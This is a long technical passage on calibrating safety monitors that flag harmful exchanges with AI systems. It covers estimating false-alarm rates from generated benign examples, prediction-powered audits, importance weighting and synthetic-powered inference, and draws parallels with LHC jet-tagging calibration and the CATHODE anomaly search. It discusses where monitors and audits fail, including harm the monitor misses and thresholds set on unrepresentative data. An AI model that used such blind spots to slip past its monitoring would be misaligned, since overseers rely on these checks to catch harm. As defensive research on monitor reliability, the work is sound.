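The top row is enough to estimate the FPR. About 420 of the 500 flags are false alarms, and nearly all the traffic is benign, so the FPR is about 0.042%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.039% to 0.044%. Unlike the flag-rate equation, this estimate doesn't require guessing π or the TPR. A plain random sample would need about two million labels to be as precise.

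The operator can use the middle row to decide whether to move the threshold. Lowering it to include this range would catch perhaps 15 more harmful exchanges a day and add nearly 4,500 false alarms, although the estimate of 15 is very rough because it is based on one harmful exchange.

The bottom row is the weak point of any such audit. The reviewers found no harm in 500 exchanges, but up to about 0.6% of the row, or 6,000 exchanges, could still be harmful, so the audit gives no useful estimate of how much harm the monitor misses. If they had found a single harmful exchange there, its weight of 1,990 would have made it outweigh everything else.

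### Adding a model's labels to the audit

A language model can label far more exchanges than people can, but it makes mistakes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to use such labels without trusting them. A predictor f labels a large sample of N cases, people label a small sample of n, and the estimate of the average is

(1/N) × Σ f(X_j) + (1/n) × Σ (Y_i − f(X_i))

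where Y_i is a human label. The first term is the model's answer for the large sample. The second measures the model's average error on the small one and removes it. The method assumes nothing about the predictor, but both samples must come from the same population. In return, it gives valid confidence intervals for quantities such as means, quantiles and regression coefficients. Angelopoulos and colleagues demonstrated it on data from proteomics, astronomy, genomics, remote sensing, census analysis and ecology.

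In an audit, X could be a flagged exchange and Y could be 1 for a false alarm and 0 for a correct flag. With 200 human labels, a false-alarm share of 84% has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. If a model also labels a month's 15,000 flags and mislabels 5% of them, equally often in each direction, combining both sets of labels lowers the standard error to 1.6 points. Reaching that with human labels alone would take about 520 of them. A model that mislabels 20% of the flags raises the standard error to 3.2 points, so the operator would do better to use only the human labels.

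*PPI++* (2023) fixes this weakness by multiplying the model's labels by a factor λ chosen from the data. When the model's labels are poor, λ moves towards zero and the estimate moves towards the one from human labels alone.

The intervals rely on a large-sample approximation, so the method is better suited to flagged outputs, where harmful and benign outputs are both common, than to raw traffic, where the human-labeled sample may contain no harmful outputs. *PERRY* (2025) explains that prediction-powered inference starts with real observations that lack labels and uses a model to supply the labels. It therefore doesn't help with generated benign examples, which have labels but aren't real observations.

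For developers who also want to use a model's labels to choose the threshold, *How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction* (2026) recommends reserving a set of trusted labels for the final calibration, since synthetic labels cannot remove the uncertainty of that step.

### Reweighting the generated examples

Another approach corrects the generated examples themselves, using the density ratio w(x) that the classifier two-sample test estimates. The developer counts each generated example w(x) times:

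weighted FPR = Σ w(x_i) × 1[s(x_i) > t] / Σ w(x_i)

where 1[s(x_i) > t] is 1 if the monitor flags the example and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this importance weighting. With exact weights and a generator that covers all real traffic, the result approaches the real FPR as the sample grows.

Unequal weights waste data, because a few heavy examples dominate the sums. The effective sample size measures the loss:

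effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means a distance d apart, the effective sample size is e^(−d²) of the original. A shift of 1 leaves 37%, a shift of 2 leaves 2%, and a shift of 3 leaves about 0.01%. Small shifts in many independent features add up. If ten features each shift by 1, a million generated examples have an effective sample size of about 45.

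The Gaussian monitor looks much better by this measure, since 87% of the generated sample remains if the developer weights by the score alone. But the FPR depends on the weights at scores above 3, and the developer can estimate those weights only from real benign examples that score that high. With enough of those examples, the developer could estimate the FPR by counting them. Weighting by the full text can add information only if the classifier generalises correctly from common messages to the rare ones that the monitor flags.

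Weighting cannot correct for real traffic that the generator never produces. In the earlier example, the generator missed only the error logs, which are 1% of real traffic. There are no generated error logs to weight more heavily, so the weighted FPR stays at 0.1% while the real FPR is 1.1%. The effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem either, because it equals the full sample size when every generated example has the same weight, here 0.99. The only sign is that the average weight is 0.99 instead of 1, and an estimated density ratio is seldom accurate enough to show that.

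*ConfHit* (2026) notes that statisticians have extended conformal p-values to shifted inputs. Weighted versions depend on the same density ratio and have the same blind spot.

### Letting real examples limit the synthetic threshold

*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) presents SPI, a method that avoids density ratios. SPI takes a threshold from a large synthetic sample but forces it to lie between two of the ranked real scores. The sizes of the two samples, the target error rate and a tuning parameter determine which two. The paper develops SPI for conformal prediction, in which a classifier outputs a set of labels that should contain the right one with, say, 95% probability. A monitor that lets through exchanges scoring below a threshold has the same structure, with the FPR as the error rate.

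For a target FPR of 0.1%, 300 real benign examples and a very large generated sample, their default setting reduces to using the threshold from the generated examples or the highest score among the real ones, whichever is higher. The FPR then averages at most 1/301, or 0.33%, however bad the generator is.

For the Gaussian monitor, the average FPR would be about 0.27%, compared with 0.56% without the real examples. If the generator were perfect, the average would be 0.09%. An ordinary conformal threshold could not flag anything with only 300 examples. SPI also never flags anything at this target with fewer than about 220 examples.

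In the main experiment, Bashari and colleagues calibrated an image classifier for 30 ImageNet categories on 15 real photographs and 1,000 pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The target was 95% coverage, meaning the set of labels should contain the right one 95% of the time. The real photographs alone were too few, so the conformal sets listed every label. The generated pictures alone gave coverage below the target for some categories. SPI produced smaller sets than the real photographs alone, and its coverage stayed within the theoretical bounds. With these sample sizes, those bounds allow an average error of at most 6.25%, against a target of 5%.

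*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to almost any statistical test. The method, GESPI, runs the test three times: on the real data at level α, on the real data at a looser level α + ε, and on the pooled real and synthetic data at level α. In a monitor, it would flag an exchange if the strict real-data test does, or if both the pooled test and the looser real-data test do. The error rate never exceeds α + ε on average, whatever the synthetic data look like. The monitor also always catches at least as much as it would using the real data alone. The paper suggests setting ε to a fraction of α, such as a fifth or a half.

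Their experiments also show why the limit matters. Calibrating only on pictures of Siberian huskies from FLUX, a newer image generator, gave 60% coverage instead of 95%, even though the pictures looked very good. For outlier detection, they used three public data sets, with a small clean sample and a larger unlabelled one from which a model had removed the most suspicious 2.5%. GESPI kept the error close to its target, and on the data set where they compared detection in detail, it caught more outliers than calibrating on the clean sample alone.

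However, that larger sample was real data, not a generator's output. The target was a 15% chance of any false alarm in a batch, with a further 10% allowed for ε, so the test did not reach the very low error rates a monitor needs.

Before launch there may be no real traffic. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) handles that case by measuring the gap between real and synthetic data on earlier tasks and assuming that the new task resembles them. *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference* (2026) also uses earlier tasks, to learn how many synthetic examples a developer can safely add and how much weight to give them. A company could treat its past products as the earlier tasks, but it would need quite a few, and the assumption would fail for a product unlike them, such as a first coding agent.

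### Retraining with a few real examples

When the ranking itself is bad, the developer has to change the classifier. Research on transfer learning for Neyman–Pearson classification covers how to do this under a limit on the FPR, using a large "source" data set to supplement a small "target" set from the population that matters.

*Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection* (Kalan, Neugut and Kpotufe, 2025) assumes that the benign class is the same in the source and target data and only the rare class differs. This fits a developer with plenty of real benign traffic and generated attacks. The procedure trains many networks that give the source data different weights, and adjusts each one to meet the FPR limit. It keeps those that miss nearly as few of the target's rare examples as the best one, then picks the one that misses the fewest of the source's rare examples. This provably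 does about as well as using the target data alone, and better when the source is informative.

The table gives the share of rare cases missed with 50 rare target examples, 2,500 rare source examples and about 4,000 ordinary target examples. The FPR limit was 10% for the loan data and 5% for the rest.

| Task | Target data only | Source and target pooled | Transfer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain, first region | 29% | 39% | 26% |
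| Heavy rain, second region | 26% | 22% | 18% |
| Heavy rain, source on another continent | 40% | 72% | 37% |
| Loan delinquency | 83% | 84% | 57% |
| Artificial data, source identical to target | 60% | 42% | 45% |

Pooling the data without a safeguard helped in two of the five tasks and made results much worse in two others. The transfer method did better than using the target data alone in all five, though in the first and third tasks the gain was no larger than the reported uncertainty.

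With a synthetic reference, the benign class also differs from real traffic. Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025) address this case in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*. Among the classifiers that meet the FPR limit on the real benign examples, they first find those that catch close to the most real harm. From these, they keep the ones with the lowest FPR on the source data, then use the source's harmful examples to choose among them. They prove that a useless source does not make the result worse and a useful one can reduce both kinds of error.

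They tested the method on rainfall data with an FPR limit of 10%, using 40 target examples and between 50 and 950 source examples per class. When the source was informative, the method kept the FPR close to the limit, whereas training on the target data alone exceeded it by more and missed more heavy rain. When the source was uninformative, the method did about as well as training on the target data alone.

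No result this strong holds at a monitor's operating threshold. The theorem requires a margin of error smaller than 7/16 of the FPR limit. This margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of real benign examples. For a limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence, the constants in the proof imply that a developer would need more than 200 million real benign examples, and a developer with that many would have little need for a generator. The method may still improve the ranking with far fewer, but the developer should then reset the threshold on held-out real examples instead of relying on the theorem.

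*Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (2026) offers a simpler check. The check compares a model trained on real data with one trained on real and synthetic data, using a few new real examples at a time. It stops as soon as there is strong enough evidence that the synthetic data help. The chance of approving a useless dataset stays below a chosen level no matter how often the developer looks at the results. But the test measures average loss, so a dataset can pass and still raise the false positive rate at the threshold.

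### When traffic changes

Each of these corrections is fitted to the traffic that supplied the real sample. A change in only the share of harmful exchanges does not affect a threshold set on benign scores. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) proves this for a related method, whose error limits still hold when the class proportions change, provided each class's own distribution stays fixed.

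Benign traffic changes over time. In the earlier example, where 1% of benign exchanges were security questions with higher scores, the correct threshold for an FPR of 0.1% would be about 3.82. If a news story tripled the share of security questions, the FPR would rise to about 0.29%, even though the monitor and each kind of message had stayed the same. The guarantees for conformal p-values and the umbrella algorithm would no longer apply. Nor would the limits in SPI and GESPI, because they come entirely from the real sample. Bashari and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation of SPI.

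Importance weights go out of date in the same way, so the developer has to retrain the underlying classifier on new traffic. A prediction-powered audit remains correct for the period it covered. But combining last month's human labels with this month's flags can bias the audit, because the model may make different mistakes on new topics.

Methods that need only a few hundred real examples let an operator replace the sample often, and older traffic can then be used in place of generated data. Bashari and colleagues tried something similar with a US survey of medical spending, using 1,000 people from an earlier panel and 15 from a later one in each age group. Coverage stayed close to the 90% target, although the two panels were already well aligned. Transfer learning could likewise use old traffic as the source and new traffic as the target.

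The flag rate shows when a new sample is due. At a million exchanges a day and a flag rate of 0.1%, the monitor flags about 1,000 exchanges a day. If exchanges are independent, that count typically varies by about 32 by chance, so a lasting rise of 10% is noticeable within days. Either a wave of attacks or a new harmless topic could cause the rise, but reviewers can usually tell which by reading a few dozen of the new flags.

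## Particle physics: classifiers trained on simulation and calibrated on collision data

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the proton collider near Geneva, also train classifiers on synthetic examples and correct them with real ones. They usually keep the threshold fixed and correct their estimate of the error rate, because they can work with a false positive rate of 1.3% as long as they don't mistake it for 1.0%.

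### Why the training examples are simulated

Two large detectors at the LHC, ATLAS and CMS, record collisions, and a separate collaboration runs each one. Many collisions produce jets, and a classifier called a tagger estimates what kind of particle started each jet. A b-tagger looks for b-jets, which contain a short-lived particle with a bottom quark. That particle typically travels a few millimetres before it decays, so some of the tracks in a b-jet start a little way from the collision. Jets with a charm quark (c-jets) look similar, but the charm particle usually decays sooner. Physicists call most other jets "light". A b-tagger's efficiency is its TPR, and its mistag rate is its FPR, which physicists measure separately for c-jets and light jets.

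A detector records the tracks and energy deposits of a real jet but not the particle that started it, so nobody can label the jet by looking at it. A simulation does record that particle. *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025) describes GN2, a b-tagger trained on about 260 million simulated jets.

*Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (Plehn, Butter and colleagues, 2024) lists precision simulation from first principles among the four key ingredients of modern particle physics. But physicists cannot calculate from first principles how quarks turn into the particles that make up a jet. Simulators approximate this step with models, and two popular programs, Pythia and Herwig, use different ones.

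The simulated detector also performs slightly better than the real one. *Calibration of the light-flavour jet mistagging efficiency of the b-tagging algorithms* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2023) reports that the simulation produces too few fake tracks and locates real ones too precisely. Both errors make the simulated mistag rate too low. The simulation can be much less accurate for rare kinds of background. For electrons that did not come from a W or Z boson, ATLAS physicists found up to 5.5 times as many in the 2022 data as in the simulation.

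### The standard calibration

Physicists first compare the tagger's scores in real and simulated data within a control region, where they know the contents well, usually because almost all of it is background. For example, a Z boson is easy to recognise when it decays to two electrons or two muons, and a jet produced along with it is usually light. ATLAS recorded about 9.6 million such collisions between 2015 and 2018.

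If the scores don't match, either the simulation has the wrong mix of jets or the tagger responds differently to real and simulated jets of the same kind. Physicists therefore measure the tagger's efficiency and mistag rates at fixed thresholds, called working points. This requires real jets whose identity they know without using the tagger.

Physicists often find jets for testing a tagger by a method called tag-and-probe. They pick a process that always produces two objects together, identify one by strict criteria (the tag), and infer what the other must be (the probe). A top quark almost always decays to a bottom quark and a W boson, so a collision that produces two top quarks should contain two b-jets. If one passes a strict selection, the other can be used to test the tagger.

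The scale factor is the ratio of the two measured efficiencies at a given working point:

SF = efficiency in real data / efficiency in simulation

The same formula gives a scale factor for a mistag rate. To estimate the scale factor's uncertainty, physicists change each doubtful feature of the simulation in turn, repeat the measurement, and combine the resulting shifts with the statistical error.

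Finally, they multiply the weight of each simulated collision by the scale factors of its jets, then repeat the analysis with the factors shifted up and down to see how much the result changes. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) notes that nearly every ATLAS and CMS analysis that relies on jet tagging applies scale factors, and that the uncertainties in those factors are often among the largest in the result.

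### A worked example

Suppose the simulation gives a mistag rate of 1.0%, and physicists measure 1.3 ± 0.1% in a control region. The scale factor is 1.3 ± 0.1. If the simulated background for a search is 1,000 events, each with one mistagged jet, the corrected background is 1,300 ± 100. If each event needs two mistagged jets, the factor applies twice, and the background becomes 1,690 ± 260.

Without the correction, physicists who recorded 1,300 events would see 300 more than the expected 1,000. Random variation is typically only about 32 events (the square root of 1,000), so they would appear to have made a discovery.

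The correction also makes a real signal harder to find. Suppose a new particle adds 300 events to the 1,300. If physicists knew the mistag rate exactly, the excess would be 8.3 standard deviations. With an uncertainty of 100 events in the background, it would be 2.8, well short of the 5 that physicists normally require for a discovery.

Physicists need about 13,000 light jets to measure a rate of 1.3% to within 0.1 percentage points. They would need about 100,000 to make the uncertainty as small as the random variation in the background.

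*Measurement of the b-jet identification efficiency in dileptonic tt̄ events* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2026) reports scale factors of this size, with light-jet values for GN2 between 1.3 and 1.5 in most score ranges. The developer of a monitor could calculate the same ratio, which would be 5.6 for the Gaussian monitor at a threshold of 3.09.

### A calibration from 2026

In *Simultaneous efficiency measurements of b- and c-jets in tt̄ events* (2026), the ATLAS Collaboration calibrated GN2 on collisions from 2022 and 2023 that produced two top quarks. It chose collisions in which one W boson decayed to an electron or muon and a neutrino, and the other to two quarks. An algorithm matched the four main jets to the quarks they came from, using energies and directions but not GN2's output.

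For the b-jet measurement, the physicists required the jet from one top quark to pass GN2's strictest threshold, then tested the tagger on the jet from the other top quark. For c-jets, they used the jets from the W boson, because they knew how often a W boson produces a charm quark.

The table gives the scale factors for jets whose momentum at right angles to the beam is 20 to 40 GeV (a unit physicists use for both energy and momentum). The strictest score range covers the 65% of simulated b-jets with the highest scores, the next range covers the following 5%, and so on.

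| Score range (share of simulated b-jets, from the highest score down) | Scale factor for b-jets | Scale factor for c-jets |
|---|---|---|
| 0–65% | 0.92 ± 0.08 | 1.34 ± 0.23 |
| 65–70% | 1.02 ± 0.09 | 0.87 ± 0.10 |
| 70–77% | 1.08 ± 0.09 | 1.00 ± 0.10 |
| 77–85% | 1.06 ± 0.07 | 0.98 ± 0.06 |
| 85–90% | 1.07 ± 0.05 | 0.94 ± 0.07 |
| 90–100% | 1.21 ± 0.52 | 1.02 ± 0.04 |

For c-jets, the simulation is least reliable in the strictest range, where real jets appear to be mistagged about a third more often than simulated ones. The scale factor in the strictest range is 1.74 ± 0.56 for jets of 140 to 250 GeV. This measurement gets harder as taggers improve, and ATLAS had to update its method because GN2 mistags fewer c-jets than its predecessor.

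Simulation predicted the relative performance of taggers more accurately than their individual rates. In simulation, at a b-jet efficiency of 70%, GN2 rejected c-jets more than 3 times as well as the older tagger DL1d, and light jets 1.6 times as well. In collision data, the factors were 3.5 and 1.8.

An analysis that uses the whole score needs more than scale factors at a few working points. *Run 3 performance and advances in heavy-flavor jet tagging in CMS* (2024) describes a correction to the shape of the score distribution. *A continuous calibration of the ATLAS flavour-tagging classifiers via optimal transportation maps* (2025) presents a learned map that shifts simulated scores until their distribution matches the distribution in collision data. Physicists can then calculate a scale factor for any threshold.

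### Measuring a very low mistag rate

Light jets are the hardest to calibrate because so few of them pass the tagger. In simulation, DL1r, an earlier ATLAS tagger, mistagged 2.5% of light jets at its loosest working point and 0.04% at its strictest. Even slight contamination of the control region can dominate measurements of rates this low. If 1% of the jets in a light-jet sample are really b-jets, and the tagger catches 70% of them, they add 0.7 percentage points to the measured mistag rate.

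In ATLAS's Z boson sample, 4% to 6% of the jets were b-jets. Light jets made up 25% of the jets that passed DL1r's loosest threshold and 1% of those that passed its strictest.

The physicists avoided this problem by modifying the tagger. DL1r relies on tracks that appear to start in front of the collision point, in the direction of the jet. Light jets have such tracks mainly because of measurement errors, which put tracks behind the collision point about as often as in front of it. If physicists reverse the sign of every track's displacement, the tagger should mistag about as many light jets as before but tag far fewer b-jets. The reversal raised the share of light jets among the jets that passed the tagger to 38% at the loosest threshold and 6% at the strictest.

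ATLAS then estimated the mistag rate of the modified tagger from the data and applied the scale factor to the original tagger. Errors in the simulation affect the two taggers differently, so it added an uncertainty of 10% to 12%, the largest systematic error in the measurement. The total uncertainty was 11% to 23%.

Even this method failed at the strictest working point, where there were too few light jets and too many b-jets and c-jets. The physicists set the scale factor there to 1 because the factors at nearby thresholds did not differ significantly from 1. A monitor's developer can face the same problem at a strict operating threshold.

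### Applying the factor outside the control region

Physicists measure a scale factor in a control region but apply it to other collisions. Multiplying out the definition shows what they assume:

corrected rate in the search = real rate in the control region × (simulated rate in the search / simulated rate in the control region)

The ratio in brackets still comes from the simulation. *Beyond Scale Variations* (2024) explains that errors cancel in such a ratio only if they are strongly correlated. If the simulation underestimates mistags by the same proportion everywhere, the correction is exact. If instead the search selects jets with more tracks, for which the true scale factor is 1.5, the background in the example is 1,500 events, two standard deviations above the prediction of 1,300 ± 100.

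One safeguard is to measure the factors separately for different jet momenta, so that a search with higher-momentum jets uses the right ones. Another is to repeat the measurement on different collisions. ATLAS's other 2026 calibration used top-quark pairs in which both W bosons decayed to an electron or muon and a neutrino. Only about 58% of the events in the main sample contained two b-jets, so the physicists used three control regions with more light jets to estimate the mix and the efficiencies together.

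The b-jet scale factors from the two calibrations agreed well. But both used top-quark pairs and the same main simulation, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the factors apply to other processes.

Physicists also replace the simulator to see how much their results depend on it. Using Herwig instead of Pythia changed ATLAS's scale factors by up to 26% for b-jets and 13% for c-jets, more than any other source of uncertainty. When they ran GN2 on jets from alternative simulators, its efficiency for b-jets changed by less than 2%, but the rate at which it mistook c-jets for b-jets fell by up to 10%. If an analysis uses a different model of jet formation from the one in the calibration, ATLAS applies a further scale factor to correct for the difference between the two simulations.

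A tagger for a hypothetical particle can't be tested on real examples of that particle. *Search for a new heavy resonance decaying to a top quark* (2026), a CMS analysis, used a tagger to recognise a new particle that decays to two bottom quarks. To estimate how well the tagger would work, the physicists used jets in which a gluon had split into two bottom quarks, and trained another classifier to select those most like the signal. The scale factors were between 0.9 and 1.3 for the efficiency, and between 0.7 and 1.2 for the mistag rate, which they measured by tag-and-probe.

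The result could be biased if the stand-in jets differ from the signal in some way the selection misses. *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in Lorentz-boosted topologies in proton-proton collisions* (2025), also from CMS, combines several calibration methods to reduce the bias of each.

A scale factor also applies only to one classifier at one threshold. For the two Anthropic systems with thresholds set on WildChat, the factors on the company's own traffic would have been 0.73 and 0.38.

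### Training a classifier to ignore a simulation error

Instead of correcting for an error afterwards, physicists can train the classifier so that the error doesn't affect its score. This is called decorrelation. One way to do it is to train a second network, the adversary, to guess from the score which of two simulators produced a jet. The classifier then minimises

total loss = classification loss − λ × adversary's loss

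where λ sets how much weight the adversary gets. The classifier does best when it separates signal from background while leaving the adversary unable to tell the simulators apart.

Ghosh and Nachman (2021), in *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties*, argue that training a classifier to ignore differences between simulators can hide an error without reducing it. Physicists often estimate the uncertainty in jet formation by comparing two simulators, Pythia and Herwig. If they train a classifier to treat jets from both alike, the estimated uncertainty shrinks, but the classifier may still be wrong about real jets, which may differ from both simulations.

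They tested this on a classifier that separates the jets of W bosons from ordinary jets. A third simulator, Sherpa, stood in for nature. They set the threshold so that 10% of W jets passed and compared how well the classifier rejected ordinary jets from each simulator. With normal training, the rejection differed by about 40% between Pythia and Herwig. Adversarial training cut this difference to about 20%, but the one between Pythia and Sherpa hardly changed. Physicists with only Pythia and Herwig would have concluded that they had halved the uncertainty. Adversarial training also made the classifier reject fewer ordinary jets.

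In a second test, Ghosh and Nachman used an approximate and a more accurate calculation of single top-quark production. Physicists usually estimate the approximation's error by doubling and halving an arbitrary energy scale in it. Adversarial training at least halved the classifier's sensitivity to that scale, but the gap between the two calculations stayed the same or grew. The classifier's background rejection fell by about half.

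Sherpa only stands in for real collisions, so these experiments don't show how large the hidden error would be in practice, but they do show that a smaller difference between two simulators is not evidence of a smaller error. Similarly, if a developer trains a monitor to give similar scores to benign messages from two language models, equal flag rates on the two sets are no longer evidence of how often it would flag real users.

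Ghosh and Nachman accept decorrelation for errors that physicists can break down into components with a clear statistical meaning. They recommend against it for theoretical errors until someone has a complete list of such components. *Beyond Scale Variations* is a later attempt to provide them for one class of calculations, by giving each independent source of error its own parameter.

### Letting the reference adjust

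Searches for unknown phenomena face a similar difficulty. With enough data, the New Physics Learning Machine, which Cappelli and colleagues used to test a generator, would flag errors in its simulated reference as new physics.

*Learning New Physics from an Imperfect Machine* (D'Agnolo, Grosso and colleagues, 2021) solves this by giving the reference an adjustable parameter for each known error, such as the detector's energy calibration. Physicists call these nuisance parameters and write them together as ν. Separate measurements, called auxiliary data, limit how far each parameter can plausibly move from its central value of zero.

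The test then compares two explanations of the data. In the first, the reference is right for some value of ν. In the second, a neural network f may also multiply the reference density at each point x by e^f(x). The test statistic is

t = 2 ln (best likelihood with the network / best likelihood without it)

Both likelihoods include the auxiliary data, so an implausible value of ν lowers both. A large t means the data differ from the reference in a way that the known errors cannot explain.

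To calculate t, they compare each explanation with the reference at ν = 0 and subtract:

t = (improvement from the network and ν together) − (improvement from ν alone)

Suppose the corrected background is 1,300 ± 100 events and the experiment records 1,450. For simplicity, let the network change only the predicted total. The first term, which treats the prediction of 1,300 as exact, is 16.7, which alone would correspond to about 4 standard deviations. But raising the scale factor within its uncertainty explains most of the excess, so the second term is 14.7. The difference, t = 2.0, corresponds to only 1.4 standard deviations.

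The full method does the same for differences in shape. In simulated experiments where the true ν was not zero, D'Agnolo and colleagues found that the first term was usually large. After they subtracted the second term, t followed the chi-squared distribution that theory predicts, whatever the value of ν. They could therefore calculate the test's false alarm rate without knowing the simulation's true errors. This works only if the network is not too flexible for the amount of data, so they chose the most flexible network for which t still followed the expected distribution.

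An adjustable reference makes some real signals harder to detect, because adjusting ν can account for any signal that looks like a known error. The method also assumes that the auxiliary data contain no new physics. It protects only against errors that have a parameter, so the network can still flag an unlisted simulation error as a discovery. D'Agnolo and colleagues acknowledge that theoretical errors lack a rigorous statistical interpretation, although physicists usually treat them like other errors.

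A developer who uses a language model as the reference would first have to define the parameters. Candidates include the share of messages on each topic and the share typed in lower case, since a small sample of real traffic is enough to estimate both.

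## Particle physics: searches whose background sample is generated by a neural network

An adjustable simulation can account for only the errors that physicists have listed. In some searches for new particles, physicists don't use simulated background. They train a neural network on real collisions, use it to generate a background sample, and train a classifier to distinguish that sample from the real data. This is the closest parallel in physics to training a monitor on synthetic benign examples.

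### CATHODE step by step

Hallin, Isaacson and colleagues (2021), in *Classifying Anomalies Through Outer Density Estimation (CATHODE)*, built their method on the bump hunt, a traditional way to look for a particle that decays into two jets. Physicists calculate the combined mass of the two jets in each collision. Ordinary collisions produce a smoothly falling distribution of masses, and a new particle would add a narrow peak at its own mass. If the particle is rare, the background hides the peak. CATHODE uses other features of the jets to remove most of the background first:

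1. Choose a signal region, which is a narrow window of masses that might contain a peak. The masses on either side of it are the sidebands.
2. Train a conditional normalizing flow on the sidebands. This is an invertible network that turns an event's features into a set of numbers with a standard normal distribution, using a transformation that depends on the event's mass.
3. Draw masses from the signal region and random normal numbers, and run the flow backwards to produce background events. The flow has seen no events with these masses, so it interpolates between the sidebands.
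4. Train a classifier to separate the real events in the signal region from the generated ones.
5. Keep only the real events that score above a threshold, at every mass.
6. Fit a smooth curve to the masses of the remaining events in the sidebands, and check whether the signal region contains more events than the curve predicts.

Nobody has to label any signal. If a share f of the real events in the signal region is signal, the ideal classifier ranks events by

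R(x) = p_data(x)/p_bg(x) = (1 − f) + f × p_sig(x)/p_bg(x)

The ratio R rises with p_sig/p_bg, so it ranks events in the same order as the best classifier trained on labelled signal. With f = 0.6%, an event 1,000 times as common in the signal as in the background has an R of about 7.

The classifier in step 4 is also a two-sample test, so it responds to the flow's errors as well as to any signal. If the flow produces some kind of background event only a seventh as often as it should, events of that kind also get an R of about 7.

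### The idealized anomaly detector

Hallin and colleagues tested CATHODE on simulated data from the LHC Olympics, a community challenge in finding hidden signals. They mixed a million ordinary two-jet events with 1,000 events from a hypothetical particle with a mass of 3.5 TeV. The signal region, from 3.3 to 3.7 TeV, contained 121,352 background events and 772 signal events, an excess of 2.2 standard deviations. The classifier used four features: the mass of the lighter jet, the difference between the two jets' masses, and, for each jet, a measure of whether it consists of two narrower sprays.

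Physicists measure the benefit of a cut by the significance improvement, TPR/√FPR. The cut multiplies the signal by the TPR and the random variation in the background by √FPR. For example, a cut that keeps 20% of the signal and 0.02% of the background improves the significance 14-fold.

To find out how much the flow's errors reduced performance, they trained the same kind of classifier on the same data with a perfect background sample from the simulator that had produced the mock background. They call this the idealized anomaly detector. It is possible only in a simulated test, and no method that compares data with a background sample should do better.

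CATHODE matched the idealized anomaly detector almost exactly. Its significance improvement peaked at 14, at a fairly low true positive rate. CWoLa Hunting, which uses real sideband events as the background sample, reached 11. ANODE, which estimates the data and background densities separately and takes their ratio, reached 6.5. A classifier trained on labelled signal beat them all, by the widest margin at high true positive rates.

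CATHODE and the idealized detector both lost power as the amount of signal in the data fell. When the signal was less than 0.25% of the background, no method that worked without labels reached a significance of 3 standard deviations. A better generator would not have helped, because the classifier had too few signal events to learn from.

These results show that a flow can interpolate four smooth features across a narrow gap when there is plenty of real data on both sides. They are much weaker evidence about a language model that writes user messages without such data.

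### Oversampling

A flow can generate more background events than the signal region contains, which physicists call oversampling. Hallin and colleagues trained the classifier on about 60,000 real events and varied the number of generated ones. Increasing that number from 60,000 to 200,000 clearly improved the result, especially at low true positive rates, but 800,000 did no better than 200,000. They weighted the two classes equally, so the extra events only reduced the noise in the classifier's sample of the flow's distribution.

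CWoLa Hunting cannot oversample, so it had only about 65,000 sideband events to train on, which partly explains its lower score. As with amplification, the benefit of oversampling depends on how well the flow has learned the real distribution.

### What the generator's errors cost

CATHODE uses generated events to help select real events, but the evidence for a particle comes from the fit to real masses. Suppose the signal region contains 120,000 background events and 770 signal events, and a cut keeps 0.1% of the background and 40% of the signal. If the flow never produces one kind of event that makes up 0.5% of the real background, that kind appears only in the real data, so the classifier gives it high scores and 600 more background events pass the cut.

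| | Accurate flow | Flow that misses 0.5% of the background |
|---|---|---|
| Background events that pass | 120 | 720 |
| Signal events that pass | 308 | 308 |
| Significance of the signal, with background fitted to real data | 28 | 11 |
| False significance without any signal, with background predicted from generated events | 0 | 55 |

If the missing kind of event is about equally common at every mass, it also passes the cut in the sidebands. The fitted curve then rises to 720 events, and the search loses more than half its sensitivity but does not produce a false discovery. If physicists instead applied the 0.1% rate measured on generated events, they would expect 120 events, find 720, and announce a particle that doesn't exist. A developer who relies on a monitor's FPR measured on generated examples makes the same mistake.

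Hallin and colleagues considered predicting the background from the generated sample. They trained CATHODE on data without any signal and counted how many real and generated events passed each threshold. The ratio of the two counts was close to 1 except at a few thresholds that few events passed. This is encouraging, but when only about 100 events remain, random variation alone is about 10%. They thought a fit to the masses was probably more robust.

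A flow can also be inaccurate in the part of the distribution where a signal would appear. In *Quirk SUEP*, Curtin, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) simulated a search for hypothetical particles that release many extra low-energy tracks. CATHODE improved significance less than the idealized detector did, mainly because the flow was inaccurate for events with unusually many tracks. Even so, the two methods needed similar amounts of signal for a discovery, except at the lowest particle mass tested.

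Adding features makes the flow's task harder. *Signal-Aware Contrastive Latent Spaces for Anomaly Detection* (Li, Nachman and Noll, 2026) notes that the flow's accuracy had limited an earlier search, which used pairs of photons, to about ten features. Li, Nachman and Noll therefore trained an encoder on simulated background and signals to compress more than 100 numbers per event into six, and ran CATHODE on those. A poor simulation can make the six features less useful, but the flow still learns their background distribution from the data. A conversation has far more than ten features, so a developer copying CATHODE would also need to compress the text or the activations.

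### When the cut distorts the mass spectrum

The fit to real data protects against false discoveries only if the cut preserves the smooth shape of the background's mass spectrum. *Resonant anomaly detection without background sculpting* (Hallin, Kasieczka and colleagues, 2022) showed how the cut can create a false peak, an effect physicists call sculpting.

One test used an artificial mass m, spread evenly from −10 to 10, with a signal region from −0.3 to 0.3. Each event had two normally distributed features with standard deviation 1 and mean c × m, so c controlled how strongly the features depended on the mass. The "data" and the "background sample" came from the same distribution, so there was no real difference for the classifier to find. When the threshold that kept 1% of events in the signal region was applied to the whole range, the mass spectrum stayed flat for c = 0.001 but became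 severely distorted for c = 0.1.

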